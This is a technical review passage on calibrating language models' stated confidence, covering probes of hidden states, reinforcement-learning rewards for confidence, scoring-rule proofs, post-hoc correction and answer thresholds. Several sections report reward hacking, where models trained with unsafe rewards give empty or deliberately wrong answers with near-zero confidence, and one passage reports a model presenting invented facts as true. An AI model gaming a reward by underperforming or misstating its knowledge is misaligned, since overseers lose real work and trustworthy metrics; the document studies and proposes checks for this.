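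Asking for confidence in a follow-up request instead of at the start slightly raised Sonnet's AUROC, to 0.959, and slightly lowered DeepSeek's, to 0.920. It also made DeepSeek underconfident, with stated confidence averaging 78% on answers that were right 91% of the time. All these AUROC figures are uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Moving one of DeepSeek's errors from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11.

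Results were weaker for longer texts. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek for biographical claims, each with its own confidence. Claims that Wikipedia supported averaged 92% confidence, and the five it contradicted averaged 83%. A reader would probably not think to check a claim marked 83%.

### A number separate from the internal signal

Miao and Ungar studied why a model's stated confidence is often worse at predicting its accuracy than a probe of its hidden states can be. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They asked each model for only an answer in one prompt, only its likelihood of solving the problem in another, and both in a joint prompt.

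They sampled 50 answers per question to estimate the model's success rate, then trained a linear probe to predict that rate from the hidden states at the end of the answer-only prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate. A second linear probe predicted the model's stated confidence number from the hidden states at the end of the confidence-only prompt.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the probes use almost entirely different combinations of the hidden-state values. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence as a number.

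The geometry alone can't prove this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Two probes at right angles can even give identical outputs if they read different values in the hidden state that always rise and fall together. To guard against missing a shared signal, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as the 79° between random sets. The models' behaviour is better evidence. On mathematics problems, the three models' stated confidence had an ECE of 15 to 36 percentage points, although their hidden states contained a usable estimate of accuracy.

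That estimate isn't necessarily self-knowledge. Results from Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a probe on mathematics problems may mostly measure how hard the problem looks.

Confidence and accuracy were less aligned in the hidden states under the joint prompt than under the confidence-only prompt. Miao and Ungar defined the confidence direction as the average hidden state in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases, and defined an accuracy direction in the same way. The cosine similarity of the two directions was as high as +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt. Under the joint prompt it fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states associated with high confidence tended to be those associated with wrong answers. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and they took the hidden states at the end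 of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Any interference must therefore come from being asked to do both tasks.

They then tested whether the confidence direction controls the stated number. They asked about the same question with 11 notes that encouraged more or less confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated a number below 25% from the average when it stated one above 75%. They steered the model by adding a multiple of this difference to its hidden states as it wrote. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the multiple. A direction computed from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia.

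To improve calibration, the researchers corrected the accuracy probe's output with isotonic regression and used the result as the target confidence for each question. They then steered the model by the amount that, on average, made it state that target. ECE on mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

These gains depend on a trained probe, since the steered number is the probe's estimate passed back through the model. Anyone with the access needed for steering could show users the probe's output directly, without generating the 50 confidence statements per question that the researchers averaged. They didn't report how that simpler method compares. The experiment is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that a model's stated confidence can change greatly while the question and the information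 about how likely the model is to solve it stay the same.

Much larger models may have a similar gap. Anthropic used a program to translate Claude Opus 5's hidden states into short English descriptions. In some transcripts where the model invented facts, the descriptions identified the content as fabricated while the model presented it as true. The transcripts came largely from an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had already flagged them, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

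## Rewarding stated confidence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state accurate confidence without a separate probe. The model writes an answer and a number for its confidence, a program grades the answer, and the reward depends on both the grade and the number. Because the program always grades the current model's answers, the grades don't go out of date as a separate predictor's labels do. But training the answer and the confidence together creates a new problem, because the model can choose answers that are easier to predict, and the easiest are those that are certain to be wrong. A predictor trained on fixed answers can lower its loss only by improving its confidence.

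### Perfect calibration without answers

The simplest reward for calibration is the Brier penalty, −(q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is the grade. A model that solves 70% of a certain kind of problem and states 70% confidence gets an average reward of −0.21. If it instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it gets 0, the highest possible reward.

Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained to answer correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0 as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

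Li and colleagues, who developed CoCA, saw the same thing when they trained a model first for correctness and then for confidence alone. Its responses became much shorter. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel (the answer is −2), the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context. ConfTuner, which also uses a Brier loss, avoids this problem because it scores only the confidence that follows an answer already written.

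### Adding a reward for right answers

Damani and colleagues therefore add 1 point for a right answer, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

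Cross-entropy doesn't work as well here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. Used as a reward, it gives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
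| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the expected reward falls until p reaches about 27% and stays below zero until p reaches about 65%. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem therefore gets a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating almost no confidence in it than by trying to solve it.

Damani and colleagues prove a general rule. Let S(q, y) be the penalty under a proper scoring rule and λ the bonus for a right answer. The honest reward never falls as p rises if

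S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. For the log score, it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no bonus is enough. Any bounded proper scoring rule is safe with a large enough bonus.

Even with this guarantee, training may not find the behaviour that earns the most reward. The guarantee also depends on the grades being right. Damani and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers because they had found that grading errors could make training unstable.

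### A test for any reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extended the rule to rewards in which the bonus itself can depend on confidence. (They are a different team from the one that studied consistent errors.) Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model expects p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and the slope of this is

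f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)].

If honest confidence earns the most, the part in square brackets is zero. The expected reward therefore rises with p as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong answer at the same confidence. Higher confidence raises f and lowers g, so the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence the model can state, and we only need to check the condition there.

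The log reward fails this test badly. At a confidence of 1%, a right answer earns −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01. Doubling the Brier penalty also fails, since at a confidence of 0 a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the doubled penalty, a model earns more on average by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Some developers may want a model to abstain then, but they should choose the threshold deliberately.

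A smaller log penalty can still leave right answers with more reward than wrong ones if confidence can't get too close to zero. Tan and colleagues had their models write whole numbers from 0 to 100, which a program converted into probabilities from 1/202 to 201/202. They multiplied the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns exactly 0, slightly more than a wrong one.

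They also show that these safe rewards can be interpreted using the scoring rule proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of q can be read as choosing to answer in every quiz with a threshold below q and to abstain in the others. The reward is then the model's average score over many quizzes. Giving an answer that is more likely to be right never lowers the expected score in any of them, so the model cannot increase its reward by choosing a worse answer.

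If all thresholds are equally common, the reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

### When models game the reward

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with safe and unsafe rewards. Their datasets included DeepMath-103K, which contains difficult mathematics problems, and a modified version of HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question comes with source texts, and the researchers removed two of these at random, which made the question harder if either was needed to answer it. The table gives the model's accuracy after training.

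| Reward | Safe? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log score | Yes | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness and 2 × Brier | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | No | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

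The model trained with the doubled Brier penalty gave 16% fewer right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than with correctness-only training. The theory predicts this, because the chance of success on a hard question is more often below the 50% threshold. Models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Models didn't always game the reward when doing so would have increased it. On the hard problems in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, correctness-only training gave an accuracy of 32.3%, well below both thresholds. Yet accuracy fell only to 31.9% with the doubled Brier penalty and 27.5% with the log score. Even below the threshold, a model has to discover gaming during training, and Tan and colleagues leave open when this happens.

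Damani and colleagues had mixed results with the log score too. In a toy task, a 7-billion-parameter model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also decline by answering −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained with the log reward, it declined almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration. When trained with the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

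On HotpotQA, the same model trained with the log reward still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, compared with 62.1% with the Brier reward. Damani and colleagues saw no sign of the model gaming the reward. But the test questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, while many training questions did not, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only on the hardest questions.

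Gaming the reward is hard to notice because it improves calibration scores. Overall accuracy can also rise during training while the model stops attempting hard questions. A developer can check for this by training a second copy of the model with a reward only for correctness, then comparing the two copies' accuracy at each level of difficulty.

### Leaning towards caution or confidence

A safe reward can still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under RLCR, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.04 on average by writing either 90% or 50% instead of 70%. With the reward from equally common quiz thresholds, it loses 0.13 for writing 90% and only 0.05 for writing 50%, so a model that is unsure of its own chances does better to state a low number. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise underconfidence more. Under one of these, the model loses 0.018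 for writing 90% and 0.024 for writing 50%.

Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards penalized it more heavily. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies were in the wrong format.

The most cautious reward also lowered accuracy in one case. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33.1% accuracy with this reward, compared with 53.1% with correctness-only training. In theory, this reward gives the model no incentive to answer worse, so a reward can pass the test for gaming and still lead to poor training results.

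### RLCR against a cross-entropy predictor

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with the standard recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often lacked the information needed to answer. For every question, the model wrote 32 responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence from 0 to 1.

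For comparison, they trained another copy with correctness-only reinforcement learning. They then trained two more 7-billion-weight models to predict whether this copy's answers were right, one with binary cross-entropy and one with the Brier score. These predictors read the question, the reasoning and the answer. This is a demanding comparison for RLCR because each predictor is a second model as large as the first.

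They repeated the whole experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results on the subject used in training and averages over unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Correctness only, cross-entropy predictor | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
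| Correctness only, Brier predictor | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After correctness-only training, the model gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, it named the wrong person with a confidence of 100. The RLCR model also named the wrong person, but with a confidence of 0.25.

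RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly on the training subjects (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA, and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics). It had little or no advantage over the cross-entropy predictor on these subjects. On HotpotQA, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21 and the predictor 0.22. On mathematics, the predictor was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

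The averages for unfamiliar questions hide large differences between datasets. The next table covers the models trained on HotpotQA and again compares each model's Brier score with the score it would get from a constant confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR Brier | Constant's Brier | RLCR ECE | Cross-entropy predictor ECE | Brier predictor ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
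| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

An average ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. RLCR clearly beat the constant only on TriviaQA. It was overconfident on SimpleQA, the hardest set, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, the easiest, which is the hard-easy effect again.

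RLCR's lower average ECE also depends on SimpleQA. Without that dataset, the cross-entropy predictor would have the lower average, at 0.16 compared with 0.18 for RLCR. The gain in discrimination is more reliable, since RLCR had a higher AUROC than the cross-entropy predictor on all six unfamiliar datasets here and on all five in the mathematics experiment.

SimpleQA is also the reason the Brier predictor seemed to transfer better after training on mathematics. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.11, against 0.64 for the cross-entropy predictor, but it did slightly worse on each of the other four datasets. In the HotpotQA experiment, too, the Brier predictor had the lower ECE only on SimpleQA. So these results don't show that the Brier score is generally a better loss for predictors used on new subjects.

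Results for other models were similar outside the training subject but weaker within it. RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence given to each different answer. Only one could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. RLCR nearly met this limit on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

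### How much the written analysis helps

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its doubts. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar datasets, but its responses to HotpotQA questions were less than half as long. When they asked the correctness-only model to write a similar analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the unfamiliar datasets. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

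Damani and colleagues trained predictors on responses with and without the analysis. The analysis helped predictors with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but those with 7 billion did about equally well without it. It may mainly spell out what a stronger predictor can already infer from the solution.

On mathematics, RLCR's analyses were often generic, so the researchers made a variant that first learned from 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The variant's ECE was 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, the lowest of any method they tried. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

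In its responses, the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from training on mathematics. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. It also raised ECE to 0.21, so fixing the mistake removed part of the variant's calibration advantage.

### Stating confidence before reasoning

In RLCR, the model states its confidence after answering, which is too late to avoid a failed attempt. In CoCA, the model states its confidence before answering, so the right target is its chance of answering the question correctly, as in P(IK). Li and colleagues estimate this chance from the group of responses that training already generates for each question. If 12 of 16 responses are right, the target is 0.75 for all of them, and a response that stated confidence s gets a confidence reward of −(s − 0.75)².

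This reward applies only to the tokens that state the confidence. The answer tokens get a separate reward, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the model gains nothing by answering badly to make its confidence look accurate. Training answers and confidence together also prevents the collapse that occurred when confidence was trained after answers.

The table compares CoCA on mathematics, its training subject, with a probe on the hidden states of a model trained only for correctness.

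| Model size | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, CoCA | ECE, probe | ECE, CoCA | AUROC, probe | AUROC, CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 39.4% | 36.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 3 billion | 46.5% | 44.9% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 47.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

CoCA was only slightly better calibrated than the probe, and it lowered accuracy by about two points. For the largest model, the probe was also better at predicting which problems the model would solve. A probe therefore remains a strong alternative on familiar questions when the hidden states are available. CoCA's larger calibration gains over the probe were mostly on other subjects.

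Li and colleagues also tried giving both rewards to the whole response. On mathematics this did slightly better than separate rewards, with an accuracy of 52.8% against 49.9% and an ECE of 0.09 against 0.12. But separate rewards gave better calibration on code and factual questions.

CoCA elicits confidence before the solution, so on mathematics its confidence was available after about 10 tokens, compared with about 840 for RLCR. But RLCR's confidence could take the finished solution into account, and its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for CoCA.

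### Stating confidence twice

Finlay and colleagues give each of CALIBER's two confidence numbers its own term in the reward. With a for the number stated before reasoning, b for the one stated after answering, s for the group's share of right answers and y for the grade, the reward is

y + [1 − (a − s)²] + [1 − (b − y)²],

plus 1 point for using the required format.

For the first number, the group's share of correct answers is mainly a less noisy target than a single grade. A single grade has the same average, so in theory it would lead to the same confidence, as the repeated copies of a question did in P(IK) training. The choice matters more for the second number. The group's share is the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so training on it would teach the model to ignore whether its own answer looks right.

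The change between the two numbers can be useful. If confidence falls from 80% to 30%, the model may have run into trouble while solving the problem, and a system could prompt it to try again.

On mathematics, the 7-billion-weight model's second confidence had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method, and the model's accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The 30-billion-weight model also had the lowest ECE on mathematics, but not the best Brier score or AUROC. Finlay and colleagues ran every method from the same starting model with the same training algorithm, so differences in set-up are unlikely to explain the gain.

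Training all the parts together from the start caused difficulties, so they trained only the first confidence and the format for a fixed number of steps, then added the rewards for correctness and for the second confidence. The first stage rewards calibration without correctness. CoCA's model stopped answering when it was trained this way, so the first stage should probably be short.

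## Correcting a predictor and deciding when to rely on it

Anyone using a confidence number should first grade a random sample of answers from the setting where people will rely on it. The earlier advice on matching users' settings, checking grades by hand and keeping some answers for testing also applies.

The next step is to draw a reliability diagram for each subject. If the points rise steadily from left to right but miss the diagonal, the confidence is on the wrong scale, and a simple formula can usually correct it. If the points form a flat line, so that answers with 90% confidence are right no more often than answers with 50%, the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and no formula will help. A single diagram for all subjects can hide both faults, as the history and chemistry example showed.

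### How many answers to grade

If a share p of the answers is right, the share in a sample of n has a standard error of

√[p(1−p)/n].

When a model is 80% accurate, an accuracy estimate from 100 graded answers has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and one from 400 has a standard error of 2. So 100 answers are enough to show that an average confidence of 90% is too high, but not that 83% is. Each subject or confidence bin that needs its own estimate needs that many graded answers of its own.

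Experiments with text classifiers give similar figures. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a separate threshold for each of several African languages, aiming for 90% reliability. With 20 labelled texts per language, reliability typically varied by 6 points from one random sample to another. This fell to about 3 points with 100 texts and 2 points with 200. The source of the labelled texts also mattered. For Moroccan Arabic, thresholds fitted on one dataset's official development texts gave only 79.8% reliability on the official test texts, whereas random splits of the same data gave 90%.

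Comparing the calibration of two models takes more labels than correcting one model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) drew 1,000 random subsets of each size to find how many labelled answers it takes to show that a base model has a lower ECE than its instruction-tuned version. In one case it took about 750.

A very accurate model needs a larger sample because the sample must contain some mistakes. If 95% of answers are right, 50 graded answers will include two or three wrong ones on average, and about one sample in 13 will include none. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) reports this problem in correcting classifiers that detect emotions in text. On one dataset, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full development set. On another, where most emotions were rare, small samples often had no positive examples, so the correction needed more labels. On a third, extra labels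 hardly helped, which suggests that the problem there wasn't one of scale.

A developer can save effort by focusing grading on the confidence levels that matter most, such as those near a threshold. Choosing answers by confidence alone doesn't bias the estimated accuracy at each level, but it does bias the estimated overall accuracy unless the developer reweights the sample.

### Three formulas for correcting the scale

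All three formulas take the predictor's confidence q, or its logit z = ln[q/(1−q)], and return a corrected confidence. As before, σ is the logistic function.

Temperature scaling: σ(z/T)

Platt scaling: σ(az + b)

Beta calibration: σ(a ln q − b ln(1−q) + c)

A program chooses the constants that minimise binary cross-entropy on the graded answers, while the predictor stays fixed. Temperature scaling has one constant, T, which pulls every confidence towards 50% if it is above 1 and away from 50% if it is below 1. Platt scaling adds a shift, so it can also lower a confidence of 50%. Beta calibration has separate constants for the two ends of the scale. Near certainty ln q is almost zero, so the result depends mostly on b, while a matters most for low confidence. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that setting a = b in beta calibration gives Platt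 scaling, and setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling.

The table applies one example of each. The Platt constants come from the earlier base-rate calculation for a fall in accuracy from 70% to 30%.

| Original confidence | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 1, b = −1.7 | Beta, a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 16% | 41% |
| 90% | 75% | 62% | 74% |
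| 99% | 91% | 95% | 91% |

This beta correction suits a predictor that is overconfident only at high probabilities. Temperature scaling would lower the 99% by the same amount, but it would also raise the 10%, which was already right. Beta calibration can still fit only certain curve shapes. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) suggests more flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, for predictors that need a complicated correction.

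Adding constants to a correction can make it worse, because they can fit the noise in a small sample. When Guo and colleagues corrected a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%, but a version of Platt scaling with thousands of constants raised it to 25.5%. With fewer than 100 graded answers, it's reasonable to fix a at 1 and fit only b, which shifts the logits until average confidence equals accuracy. A developer can also fit one slope for all subjects and a separate shift for each.

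A stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the program has to replace it with something like 99.5% before applying any of the formulas.

### Why a correction can't create discrimination

With positive slopes, all three formulas preserve the order of the answers, so they leave AUROC unchanged. If the original confidences barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the best correction gives every answer nearly the same confidence. In an extreme case from *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.2-3B answered 57.6% of 2,000 questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.510, barely better than guessing. Temperature scaling needed a T of 17.6, which compressed every confidence to between 44% and 56%.

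Correction lowered ECE from 0.170 to 0.047, but the Brier score was 0.250, slightly worse than the 0.244 from giving every answer a confidence of 57.6%. A version of P(True) for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.694. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.029 and its values still ranged from 14% to 86%. Using a better signal therefore helped much more than correcting the poor one.

### Corrections that no longer fit

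A correction works best when the answers used to fit it resemble the answers people will get. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions, taking confidence from the probabilities of the options. They fitted the temperature once on similar multiple-choice questions and once on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset. The table gives the ECE.

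| Model | No correction | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The Alpaca temperature was worse than no correction for two of the models, but for OLMo it worked almost as well as the matched temperature. Knowing in advance whether it would help therefore required graded answers from the new setting.

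Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model so that its probabilities are less concentrated. This transferred better, with an ECE of 0.105 for Llama and 0.082 for Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. When similar questions were available for fitting, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than fine-tuning for all four models.

Retraining the model can also make a correction obsolete. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) retrained a model with 8 billion weights five times and compared the original temperature with one refitted each round. When the model learned from reference data, the original temperature gave an ECE of 0.247, against 0.059 for the refitted one. In one run where the model learned from its own output, the original was nearly as good as the refitted one (0.086 against 0.084). Developers should therefore use the fresh grades they collect after an update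 to check the correction as well as the predictor.

### Broader training and agreement among samples

If the ranking is poor, the predictor needs better information. The most obvious repair is to train it on more kinds of question, and the earlier comparison of P(IK) trained on one task and on four supports this. But broad training didn't guarantee good calibration in Kapoor and colleagues' coding test. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, their trained predictor raised AUROC from 47.1% to 70.2%, while ECE worsened from 52.7% to 56.1%. The test had only 62 problems, and LLaMA-2 7B solved just two of them, so its AUROC of 80% is very weak evidence about ranking.

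The evidence for adding agreement among samples to stated confidence is mixed. For Llama 3.2-3B, Hedna and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.728, far above the 0.510 of stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement among three further samples. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, but both changes could easily be due to chance. Agreement is probably most useful when a model's stated confidence predicts correctness poorly.

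Combining signals can also cause overconfidence. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and two independent signals each give it 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second signal only repeats the first, the right figure is still 80%. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) found this overconfidence when they combined the confidence of two models that had discussed a question. They multiplied the combined logit by a discount w, fitted on graded answers. In the example above, a w of ½ would bring 94% back to 80%. The discount improved calibration, and because it is temperature scaling with T = 1/w, it didn't change the ranking.

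### Self-training on P(True)

Hedna and colleagues propose a way to adapt stated confidence while the model is in use, without grading the new answers. A program monitors the entropy of the model's output. When the entropy shifts, which suggests a new kind of question, the program starts a round of training on the next 50 questions. For each one, a frozen copy of the model computes P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives, and the program converts these into a relative score. If the stated confidence is far from that score, the program adjusts a small set of low-rank adapters to move the confidence part of the way toward the score.

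They tested this on a stream of 2,000 questions from four datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the P(True) score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

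ECE fell by 56% to 78%, but the ranking got worse for three of the four models. In every case, the P(True) score ranked the answers better than the confidence trained on it. A developer who wants to pick out doubtful answers is therefore better off using the score directly, although this takes about six runs of the model per question instead of two to five.

The method is also less independent of grades than it appears. The researchers chose a scaling constant for each model family from preliminary runs, and each chosen constant gives the lowest ECE of the values they report. Question order also mattered. When they reversed the order of the four datasets, ECE for Llama 3.1-8B fell by only 16%.

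The choice of training target mattered most. When Hedna and colleagues replaced P(True) with agreement among ten samples, ECE for Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, much worse than with no training. They blame overconfidence in the agreement scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the scores had an ECE of only 0.093 when used directly. A developer shouldn't run this kind of training without some graded answers to check it. Training on P(True) also won't reliably catch confident errors, because the P(True) targets come from the same model that made the errors.

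### When to answer

Under the quiz rule from the previous section, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). An answer with a chance p of being right therefore earns, on average,

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. If t is 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, and an answer with a true 90% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average. But if answers marked 90% are right only 62% of the time, as in the base-rate example, each one loses 0.9 points on average, and a system that relies on the stated confidence would do worse than one that never answers.

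*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends that the question's instructions state the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer, which determine when a guess is worthwhile. In most applications, it is easier to estimate the harm of a wrong answer first and calculate the threshold from it. If a wrong answer does C times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is C/(1+C).

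If the model can defer to an expert who is always right, with a deduction of f points, deferring scores 1 − f, and the model should answer only when p is above 1 − f/(1+C). With C = 4 and f = 0.5, the option to defer raises the threshold from 80% to 90%.

The threshold applies to each answer, so an average accuracy above it isn't enough. Predictor B from the earlier example was right on 57 of the 60 answers it assigned 99% confidence and on 13 of the 40 it assigned 80%. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so the threshold is 50%. A system that uses B's numbers as they are gives all 100 answers and earns 70 − 30 = 40 points. Giving only the 60 most confident answers earns 57 − 3 = 54.

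### The most confident of many answers

Systems often generate several answers and keep the one with the highest confidence. This tends to favor answers that are more likely to be right, but also answers whose confidence is too high. Suppose ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, and the predictor's estimates scatter around 70% with a typical error of 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 85%, but the chosen answer still has only a 70% chance of being right.

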